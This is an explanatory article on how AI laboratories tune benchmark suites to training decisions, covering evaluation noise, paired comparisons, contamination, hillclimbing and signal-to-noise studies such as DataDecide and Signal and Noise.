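# How AI laboratories tune their evaluation suites to training decisions, and what this does to measured progress

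## What an evaluation suite does inside a laboratory

AI laboratories measure large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, is a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and SWE-bench asks a model to fix real faults in software projects. Most people see benchmark scores in release announcements, where a developer compares its new model with older ones. Engineers use the scores far more often in the months before a release, to decide which text to train on, which settings to use and which version of the model to keep. Developers also alter the benchmarks to make these decisions easier, so the altered tests help shape a model before they are used to measure its progress.

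### How developers train and score a model

A training run trains a model, fully or partly, under a fixed recipe of data, architecture and settings. A program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the model predicts text better. Pretraining comes first and uses broad text, mostly from the web. Midtraining continues with selected higher-quality text and task data such as worked mathematics. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It starts with instruction tuning on example answers and later uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the program reinforces those that earn a reward.

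The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, made a family of open models. Ai2 trained the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and score them. Often they only want to confirm that the model is still learning, but sometimes they use the scores to make a choice. The Olmo team ran midtraining twice in parallel, merged models from the two runs, and used evaluations to decide which checkpoint to take forward.

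There are two common ways to score a model on a benchmark. The software can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the offered answers, and count the question as correct if the right answer has the highest. Or the model can write out an answer, from which a program extracts the final letter or number. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, notes that the first method is more common in pretraining, when models cannot yet keep to a question-and-answer format, and that the second is standard in post-training. He also reports that formatting alone can drop a model's performance from 60% to near zero. So to know what a laboratory measured, a reader needs the whole evaluation suite, meaning a set of benchmarks with fixed prompts, metrics and rules for averaging, and not just the name of a benchmark.

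### Two jobs with different requirements

Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, points out that benchmark results help developers identify better models and help users choose among finished ones. One suite can do both jobs, but they call for different tests. A Hugging Face guide, Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, advises model builders to look for benchmarks that run quickly and cheaply and that separate good candidates from bad ones, since they will run them repeatedly. A user needs tests that match the work the model will do, even if that means writing new ones.

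HellaSwag shows how much a benchmark's usefulness to developers can differ from its usefulness to customers. Released in 2019, it asks a model to pick the sentence that plausibly continues a description of an everyday activity. Open Evals grouped it with older commonsense tests that are now too easy and have partly leaked into training data, and recommended using them only for pretraining evaluations and ablations, which are experiments that train models differing in one choice and compare their scores. A customer in 2026 would learn almost nothing about a finished assistant from a high HellaSwag score. But the questions are still hard enough for a small, half-trained model that its score moves when the training data changes, which is what its developers need.

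### The loop, with an invented example

Suppose a laboratory has two candidate collections of web text for its next model. Dataset A is a broad crawl with light filtering. Dataset B keeps only pages that resemble textbooks and reference works. The laboratory wants the one that will produce the better large model, but training a large model on each would take too much time and money. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That estimate largely covers applying their best recipe and leaves out the research that might have led to a different one.

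The laboratory first picks, say, ten benchmarks, including a science quiz of 500 questions, a commonsense test, a reading test and a set of programming problems. This choice already influences the outcome. Open Evals observes that the choice of tasks determines what a developer will be optimising for. A suite of mostly school-like questions favours the dataset of textbook-like pages, while questions about slang, local news or how to fix a washing machine might favour A.

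The engineers then train two small models, one on A and one on B, with everything else equal. Each has 1.5 billion parameters and trains on 30 billion tokens, a scale Hugging Face's researchers have used for real experiments of this kind. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so pretraining a model like the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes several thousand times as much as each small run.

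Then the engineers compare scores. On the science quiz, the model trained on A gets 41% and the model trained on B gets 44%, a difference of 15 questions. On the commonsense test, A leads by two points. Neither model solves any programming problems. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, B is ahead by 0.8 points. The engineers cannot tell from one pair of runs whether B would still be ahead if they had shuffled the training text differently. Ettinger and colleagues describe this problem with small models, which do no better than guessing on some tasks. On others, the differences are hard to distinguish from noise, the variation in a score that is unrelated to the choice being tested.

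The laboratory still has to decide, and it keeps B. B becomes the baseline for the next ablation, which might compare stricter and looser versions of its filter, and the winner of that comparison becomes the baseline for another. Later experiments therefore build on any wrong choice made at this stage.

Engineers later scale up to check whether their early results hold. If one dataset beats another at 30 billion tokens, developers want the same ranking at 300 billion. According to Open Evals, nobody can prove this in advance. The best a developer can do is check that the ranking has stopped changing during the small runs. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), the announcement of a software tool for this work, describes the same routine. After each change to data, architecture or settings, and each increase in scale, engineers rerun the benchmarks on new checkpoints and check whether earlier gains still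 hold.

In the example, two faults in the suite appear with the larger models. The commonsense score jumps by two points between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run, as much as A's whole lead. The reading test is saturated, with every candidate now scoring about 95%. Lambert explains that as scores approach the ceiling, the questions models still get wrong are mainly the hardest and the mislabelled ones, and the benchmark no longer separates one model from another.

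So the laboratory adds 1,500 questions to the science quiz, drops the commonsense test, and finds a harder reading test. For the small models, it replaces the count of solved programming problems with the probability each model gives to a correct program, which changes long before the model solves its first problem. Real laboratories have made similar changes. Ettinger and colleagues averaged scores over clusters of related tasks, developed substitute measures for small models, and enlarged or removed noisy tasks. Researchers at Ai2 found that a benchmark's usefulness for training decisions can be predicted from its ratio of signal to noise, which compares how far it spreads models apart with how much its scores fluctuate.

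Each repair is sensible by itself, but the commonsense test was the only one on which A led. The models are too small and the test too noisy to tell whether that lead was luck or the only sign of something models learn from A but not from B. If it was luck, dropping the test removed a distraction. Otherwise, the laboratory has stopped looking for a real difference between A and B.

The laboratory repeats the loop with the new suite many times, then trains its final model and publishes a selection of scores. Readers see those scores and perhaps a few tidy ablations, but not the discarded benchmarks or the comparisons that came out the wrong way. Research reports show only what worked, with what Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) calls "a bit of rosy retrospection". If the published benchmarks come from the development suite, which engineers consulted while decisions were still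 open, the training methods already favour good results on them. Open Evals therefore call reporting these results for the final model "slightly biased", though the size of the bias is an empirical question. A developer can guard against it with a held-out suite that nobody consults until the decisions are finished.

### Lambert's thesis

In *Building on evaluation quicksand*, an essay published in his newsletter Interconnects on 16 October 2024, Lambert wrote that teams inside the leading laboratories tune evaluation suites "to suit their internal needs". The tuning reduces noise on the signals a laboratory cares about most. This increases statistical power, the probability that a comparison detects a true difference of a given size, and so helps the laboratory make better-informed choices between training runs. Lambert also wrote that laboratories concentrate on a limited set of evaluations,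 which creates "a close link between evaluation and training". MMLU was once central in this way, and he guessed that GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had replaced it.

Lambert restates this more bluntly in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture from his course on post-training. He says developers choose data mixes, settings and the checkpoint to release "off benchmark numbers", and that "the real product of a good internal eval is statistical power". He also estimates that the limited set contains about fifty prioritised evaluations, of which the public sees a subset.

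Lambert wrote the essay while he was a researcher at Ai2, where he had worked since October 2023. (He had left by the time of the lecture.) He knew the loop firsthand from Ai2's own models, but he was outside the closed laboratories he was writing about. He inferred what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do from their publications and from what circulates in the field, and he was open about this. He referred to "rumors" of custom prompts and wrote that he had no way of knowing whether Anthropic's Claude uses special thinking tokens during tests. He did not accuse anyone of cheating, and he saw good intentions behind the numbers, "starting with the technical teams".

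One half of the thesis, that a less noisy test separates training runs more reliably, is close to a statistical truism, and anyone with open models can measure the size of the effect. It is much harder to establish from outside how tightly a few favoured tests steer the training of closed models. Lambert himself stresses that popular benchmarks also reflect the training goals of their time, so when a capability and its benchmark rise together, the benchmark need not have been the cause.

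### Noise reduction, hillclimbing, training on the task, contamination

Critics of benchmark scores often conflate practices that have different effects. One of these, reducing noise, changes the test but not the model. When the laboratory in the example enlarges its science quiz from 500 to 2,000 questions, the two small models stay the same, but the engineers can tell more reliably whether one is better at science than the other. Repeating a test also reduces noise. Lambert recalls that LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, went from one of the noisier benchmarks to a very stable one when the Olmo 3 team averaged ten attempts.

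In hillclimbing, a developer repeatedly changes a model or recipe and keeps the changes that raise a chosen score. If the laboratory tries twenty settings of B's filter and keeps the one with the best quiz result, part of the gain is probably real, and part may come from selecting a lucky result. A less noisy test reduces the share of luck. It also makes hillclimbing more efficient, whatever the test covers, so better measurement can increase the influence of the favoured benchmarks on the model.

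Training on the test task goes a step further by adding material that resembles a benchmark's format or subject but does not contain its questions. The laboratory might add many multiple-choice science worksheets to B. GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, both come with official training sets, and Lambert insists that improving by training on these sets is very different from learning to solve such problems from general mathematical text. He still considers it reasonable to use them if the laboratory does not treat the benchmark as a core measure, because good data like this is scarce. What a model learns this way can be narrow. Open Evals report that Meta's Llama 3.1 models found correct answers to hard MATH problems but scored poorly on a public leaderboard, because they had adapted to GSM8K's prompt format and did not switch to the one the leaderboard required.

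Contamination means that the training data contains the actual test questions or answers. It can happen without bad intent, because benchmarks sit on public web pages that crawlers collect, and a filter that prefers textbook-like text, such as B's, could easily favour a page with quiz questions and an answer key. Fifteen leaked questions could account for B's entire early lead. Developers check for contamination by searching for strings of words that appear in both training and test data. The Tülu 3 team, which built an earlier Ai2 model, found MATH problems in the popular training set NuminaMath this way. The search is imperfect. Lambert mentions training data that keeps the wording of a benchmark problem and changes only the numbers, which falls somewhere between contamination and training on the task. Interconnects traced one leak to a language model that had been asked to invent new prompts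 but reproduced passages of up to 13 words from an evaluation set.

Finally, suppose that B's descendants gain ten points on the science quiz over a year of development. The model may know more science, the engineers may have repeatedly kept variants that scored well by luck, the worksheets may have taught it the format, or the answer key may have got into the training data. The published score would be the same in each case, and it would not reflect whatever the dropped commonsense test used to detect. The evidence therefore has to show how far tuning an evaluation suite to training decisions improves the measurement of progress, overstates progress, or changes its direction.

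## How noise limits the comparison of two training runs

In the invented example, the model trained on dataset B answered 15 more of the 500 science questions correctly than the model trained on dataset A, and the engineers could not tell whether the difference was more than noise. Standard statistics can quantify this uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the formulas for language models at a time when developers usually printed the highest score in bold and left out error bars. The same formulas show why a developer would want to change its tests.

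### The error in one score

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that somebody could have written. A model has a true accuracy p on the whole pool. Its score on a sample of n questions will usually miss p by a little, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a model that would get 60% of the whole pool right, the standard error on GPQA Diamond, a widely used 198-question version of GPQA, is about 3.5 points, so the model could easily score 55% or 65%. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and a score below 59% or above 61% would be surprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because it shrinks in proportion to the square root of n.

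The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated, which is often false. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in scores from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, so DROP carries about as much information as 1,000 unrelated questions.

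### Testing both models on the same questions

A developer choosing between two datasets cares about the standard error of the difference between the scores of the models trained on them. If the two models had answered different questions, that error would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For the science quiz, this gives 3.1 points, slightly more than B's lead.

But both models answered the same 500 questions, and some questions are easy or hard for both. These contribute nothing to the difference, so the engineers can compare the models question by question:

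Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When the models agree more about which questions are hard, the covariance is larger and the standard error of the difference is smaller. Suppose they disagree on 105 questions, where B is right on 60 and A on 45. The standard error then falls from 3.1 points to 2.0. B's lead is now 1.5 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 2,000 questions in the quiz and the same proportions, the lead would be almost three standard errors.

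This paired comparison needs no new data, since the developer already has both models' answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied it to more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the error of the paired difference was about as large as the error of a single model's score, and so roughly 30% smaller than the error of the unpaired difference. By this rule, two models scoring near 60% must differ by about seven points on GPQA Diamond for the gap to be statistically significant, but by less than one point on MMLU.

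### Where the noise comes from

The choice of questions is one source of error, and rerunning the test cannot reduce it. If a developer runs the same 198 questions a hundred times, the average approaches the model's accuracy on those questions, but the developer still does not know how the model would do on another 198.

Random decoding is a second source of noise. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the software processes together. A tiny difference in rounding can change which token the model picks.

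The effect grows when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses and at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 did not help. In one case at temperature 0, two attempts were identical for 93 tokens, then one planned to search for a particular class and the other to check the source code more generally. The first ended with a patch in the wrong place, the second with a working fix. Scores on a single task can vary widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, reports an agent whose score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software returned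 to the same starting state before each run.

Training itself is a third source of noise. Each run starts from random parameters and reads its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial parameters. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on HellaSwag, 0.41 on GSM8K and 1.11 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Data order matters about as much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the prediction error of small models had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Any small disturbance seems enough to change the course of training, and a second one seems to add little.

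Noise also limits comparisons of fine-tuning runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially compared recipes on the assumption that the same recipe would score the same twice. When one recipe was repeated with different seeds, the spread in scores was roughly twice the usual error bar from question sampling. The paper concluded that it had been reporting "differences finer than our ruler could resolve".

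Madaan and colleagues think the spread in scores between seeds is closer to what a developer needs for comparing two data mixes than the usual confidence interval, which is wider. Wang objects that experiments comparing seeds use a fixed set of questions and therefore miss the error from choosing them. Whether the spread between seeds is enough depends on what the developer wants to claim. It is enough to show that training on mix B reliably gives a higher score on a particular 500-question science quiz. To conclude that B teaches more science, the developer also has to account for the choice of questions, because B may just happen to cover more of these 500.

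Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints of one run because training keeps adjusting the parameters. Yes-or-no tests are especially prone to this. Ettinger and colleagues saw models swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no, which changes the score without any change in the model's underlying capability.

The last source of noise is infrastructure, the machines and software that run the test. Lambert's examples are the number of requests processed together and how the software splits a model across processors. Infrastructure affects agents' scores more because agents install packages and run programs during the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for computing resources. The score was six points higher with no limits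 than with the strictest limits.

Under the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that briefly exceeded its recommended memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors. Tripling the memory allowance cut this to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the attempts that hit these errors would have failed anyway. With still more memory, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use approaches that needed the extra memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less. The same memory limit can therefore favour one model's approach over another's.

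The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the test configurations match. Time limits can matter more. Lambert reports in his lecture that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2 when testers made the limits three to five times longer. Infrastructure problems can also prevent tasks from running. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason.

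Repeated testing removes only part of all this:

| Source of noise | Does retesting the same checkpoint reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | No | More questions; paired comparison |
| Random decoding | Yes | Scoring probabilities instead of sampled answers |
| Training seed and data order | No | Training each recipe several times |
| Movement between checkpoints | No | Averaging several checkpoints |
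| Occasional crashes and slow servers | Yes, if the runs are spread over time | Dedicated machines |
| Fixed limits on time or memory | No | Identical, published limits |

### How many repeats a one-point gain requires

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues measured the part of the noise that retesting can reduce. They ran their post-training benchmarks three times on each of 14 models, some their own and some from other developers. For each benchmark, they calculated the standard deviation of each model's three scores, then averaged these across the models. The average was 1.48 points for GPQA and 0.22 for MMLU.

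Other teams have also found that scores vary more between runs on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU or its harder version, MMLU-Pro. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives standard deviations over five runs of about 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.14 on MMLU-Pro. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which repeated the training as well as the evaluation, reports standard deviations of 1.0 on GPQA Diamond and 0.1 on MMLU for a reasoning model.

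From such a standard deviation, σ, a developer can work out how many repeats a comparison needs. If each model takes the test k times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/k). Testing at the 5% level means accepting a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. To have 80% power, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. For a true difference of δ points, this gives:

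k = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

With δ = 1, the number of repeats per model is about 15.7σ². The table applies this formula to six of the Olmo 3 measurements. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge chat answers, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs per model to detect a 1-point gain | Smallest gain detectable with three runs, in points |
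|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 35 | 3.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 25 | 2.8 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 13 | 2.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | 5 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 1 | 0.5 |

The estimate of 35 runs for GPQA is probably too low, because a standard deviation calculated from only three runs is about 11% below the true value on average. Correcting for that raises the estimate to about 44. Even with that many runs, the developer could show only that one finished model beats another on these questions. To show that a training recipe is better, it would have to repeat the training. Given the seed variation that Madaan and colleagues measured on HumanEval, detecting a one-point gain would take about 20 separately trained models per recipe.

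Few developers can pay to repeat training runs with different random seeds. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web text, did train five models on its own data and five on a rival's, and its worst model beat the rival's best. But these models had only 400 million parameters, and the paper did not measure seed variation at larger sizes because pretraining is so expensive.

The cost of evaluation therefore favours low-noise benchmarks, even if nobody thinks they test anything more important. Ettinger and colleagues already spent between 10% and 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while developing the post-training recipe for their 7-billion-parameter model. If a laboratory has the budget for only three runs of each test, its engineers can act on a half-point gain on MMLU but have to treat a three-point gain on GPQA as possible luck. Over many decisions, MMLU results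 will determine more of their choices than GPQA results.

Counting runs exaggerates the contrast between GPQA and MMLU, because MMLU has many more questions. Thirty-five runs of the 198-question GPQA take about 6,900 answers per model, about half as many as one run of MMLU. But those runs repeat the same 198 questions, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens for each answer.

The expense of repeated runs is hard to avoid when evaluating agents. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs per agent at the median noise they observed. Comparing two agents would therefore take 36,000 task attempts, or about 15 billion tokens at the average attempt length in their experiment. A thorough run of a modern agentic suite can cost more than $100,000, according to Lambert, so a developer will not repeat it for every change to the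 training data. Researchers also weigh noise against signal, because a test with little noise is still of little use if its score doesn't change when the model improves.

### What the remedies cost

Adding questions is the most dependable remedy because it reduces the error from both question choice and decoding. In an example with typical variation, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% power. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues could switch from samples of 1,000 questions to the full benchmarks where these were larger. A test like GPQA has no unused questions to add, so somebody has to pay experts to write new ones.

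Averaging several answers to each question is easier to arrange. The Olmo team averages 32 answers to each problem on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest. This reduces noise only up to a point, because the error from the choice of questions remains. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On a 198-question test, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5, but takes ten times the compute.

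Wang found larger gains in practice. On HumanEval, pairing alone reduces the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Nearly the same questions are hard for closely related models, so pairing leaves little noise besides that from decoding, which makes the method well suited to ablations.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, for example, a model's chance of being right might vary evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, a question it would get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. The error of a single run is as large as before, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so repeating the run no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature may also change the model's behaviour.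 Ettinger and colleagues found that the output of their reasoning models quickly degenerated at low temperatures.

Developers can also average results over several checkpoints, which they have usually saved anyway. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per question, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. After averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the lead grew to 3.5 standard errors. This method requires testing five checkpoints instead of one, and it measures performance over a stretch of training, whereas the laboratory will release a single model. Neighbouring checkpoints also share a seed, so averaging them cannot show whether a new run would turn out the same way.

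Continuous metrics, such as the probability that the example laboratory used for its programming problems, get more information from each question than accuracy does. If the model answers without reasoning first, using the probability of the correct answer also eliminates decoding noise. Madaan and colleagues compared the two kinds of metric by dividing the mean score by the standard deviation across their ten seeds. On HumanEval, this ratio was about 7 for accuracy and 124 for a continuous measure.

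Such ratios can make a test look more useful than it is. The same models answered 26% of MMLU's four-option questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve, yet MMLU's ratio was 52 for accuracy and 348 for the continuous measure. The ratios can be this high because ten models performing at chance will get very similar scores. The continuous measure also did not always follow training better than accuracy did. On GSM8K, it rose and fell more erratically.

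For MMLU, a change of format helped more. In the standard version, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze version, the prompt doesn't list them, and the software checks which option's text the model rates as the likeliest continuation of the question. Switching to the cloze version reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 0.57 points to 0.22, and scores rose steadily during training instead of hovering around 25%. However, the cloze version measures a somewhat different skill. Meta's Llama 3 70B scores 79% on the standard version and 61% on the cloze version. Across 70 finished models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.92, so the cloze score is a good predictor of the standard one, at least for models like those.

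## Experiments on choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

A less noisy test helps a laboratory only if it leads to better choices. Checking this requires training the large model on every candidate dataset, including those that looked worst in the small runs. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at a modest scale in *DataDecide*. They used about 820,000 processor-hours, roughly 60% of the estimate for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and released all their models so that others could test new methods on them.

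### How often small models pick the right corpus

The experiment compares 25 corpora of training text, including well-known web collections, mixtures of these, and versions with stricter filters or without certain sources, such as computer code. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size. They scored the models on the cloze versions of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks in OLMES, a suite that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and the two parts of ARC, a school science test.

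For any two corpora, the better one is by definition the one whose 1-billion-parameter models score higher, averaged over the three seeds. A small model gets the decision right if it puts the two corpora in the same order. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which this happens:

Decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1{sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)}

P is the set of all pairs of corpora, so 25 corpora give 300 pairs. For each corpus, ŷ is the small model's score and y is the large model's score. The expression in braces is 1 if the two differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise, so guessing would give about 50%.

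Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, which leaves about 60 wrong, though a few of those may be errors in the answer key. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two points even at the largest size, so three runs do not always show which corpus is better. Each 150-million-parameter run needs only about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, because the smaller model is also trained on fewer tokens.

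The benchmarks differed greatly in how much compute they needed to rank the corpora. ARC Easy ranked the corpora fairly well with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while HellaSwag needed far larger models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was hardly better than guessing until the researchers used half-finished runs of the 1-billion-parameter target models. They also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law, a curve that extrapolates from several small model sizes to a large one, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

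Changing the metric helped more. When the researchers scored small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, with 0.01% of the target compute. The small models solve almost none of the problems in the programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of short Python exercises), but the probabilities they gave to correct programs still mostly predicted which corpora would make the large models solve more problems. Once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target compute, plain accuracy tended to predict better.

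### Measuring signal and noise

Magnusson and colleagues noticed that the benchmarks with good decision accuracy either spread the corpora widely or varied little between runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this observation into a number that a developer can calculate before making a decision. They define signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score m̄:

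Signal = max |m_j − m_k| / m̄

The models in this comparison have to be of similar size and training cost. Noise is the relative standard deviation of the scores from the last n checkpoints of a single run:

Noise = √(Σ(m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1)) / m̄

Here m̄ is the mean over those checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. In one comparison of small models, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had almost the same signal (0.054 and 0.056). But MMLU's scores fluctuated by about 0.4% of their mean and CommonsenseQA's by about 1%, which gives ratios of roughly 13.5 and 5.6.

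Measuring noise from late checkpoints requires no extra training, but it leaves out the variation between seeds. To check whether this matters, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order), so checkpoint noise can be used to identify the noisier benchmarks.

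Across the OLMES benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy (R² = 0.626). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The 63% figure is slightly inflated because the researchers compared more than 20 definitions of signal and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy. A table in their appendix also gives an R² of only 0.569 for that definition. The choice among the best definitions made little difference, though, since defining signal as the relative standard deviation of the models' scores gave an R² of 0.566.

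The ratio tracks ranking accuracy less closely among the other benchmarks tested. SQuAD, a reading test, has a ratio of 23.8 and ARC Easy has a ratio of 21.0, but small models ranked only 60% of pairs correctly on SQuAD, compared with 93% on ARC Easy. A low ratio is a good reason to distrust a benchmark, but even when the ratio is high, a result may not hold at a larger scale.

The abstract of one version of *Signal and Noise* lists 375 models and 900,000 evaluation results, while the conference abstract lists 465 models and 50,000 results. The groups of models in the appendix add up to 465, but 120 of these are the last 30 checkpoints from each of four training runs.

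The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on model size. HellaSwag's ratio fell from about 40 among models comparable to a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 8 at 32 billion parameters, as the scores of strong models bunched near the top. The ratio for a 500-problem version of MATH rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. A developer therefore has to select benchmarks again as its models grow.

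### Three attempts to improve the ratio

Heineman and colleagues first tried dropping the noisy parts of a benchmark. MMLU's score is an average over 57 subjects, and they added the subjects one at a time, starting with the one that had the highest signal-to-noise ratio. The average of the top 16 had a higher ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They did the same with AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Using only six of its subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points over the full set. In Ai2's announcement, they say that filtering MMLU also cut the error in predicting a larger model's score by 32%.

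These gains may somewhat overstate the benefit for future decisions, because the same 25 corpora served both to pick the subjects and to test the selection. A subject can get a high signal-to-noise ratio partly because its scores happened to spread widely on those corpora. Still, the result qualifies the advice to add questions, since a longer test does not stop a model's answers from changing between checkpoints. For some benchmarks, adding questions helped little beyond about 1,000, and a random 1,000 questions from ARC Easy gave better decisions than all of MMLU.

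In the second attempt, the researchers averaged the scores of the last five checkpoints instead of using only the final one. Doing this for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy for the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Most individual benchmarks changed by about a point or less, and a few got worse, such as MMLU-Pro, which fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. Those figures use a continuous metric. With ordinary accuracy and pass rates, averaging raised decision accuracy for the 30-task average much more, from 62% to 77%. Averaging also made the ranking of partly trained models a better guide to the final ranking at almost every point in training, which helps engineers who want to stop a run early.

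The third and most effective change was to replace accuracy with bits-per-byte. This is the negative log-likelihood, in bits, that a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes:

Bits-per-byte = −log₂ p(answer | question) / bytes in answer

If a model gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is ten bits, the result is 1. Lower is better.

Bits-per-byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks when models with 150 million parameters were used to predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters. It also lowered prediction error on 73% of the benchmarks. Prediction error is the gap between a 13-billion-parameter model's real score and the score forecast by a scaling law, as a percentage of the real score. The table gives results for accuracy (or the benchmark's usual metric) first and bits-per-byte second. Minerva MATH is a version of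 MATH, and BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy, % | Prediction error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51 → 90 | 11.9 → 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46 → 77 | 38.6 → 5.9 |
| MBPP | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68 → 95 | 23.6 → 1.0 |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89 → 92 | 4.3 → 0.4 |
| BoolQ | 1.5 → 64.8 | 48 → 62 | 5.1 → 6.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 69 → 66 | 3.6 → 5.9 |
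| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60 → 62 | 7.6 → 27.8 |
| BBH | 3.6 → 2.5 | 65 → 55 | 67.1 → 12.9 |

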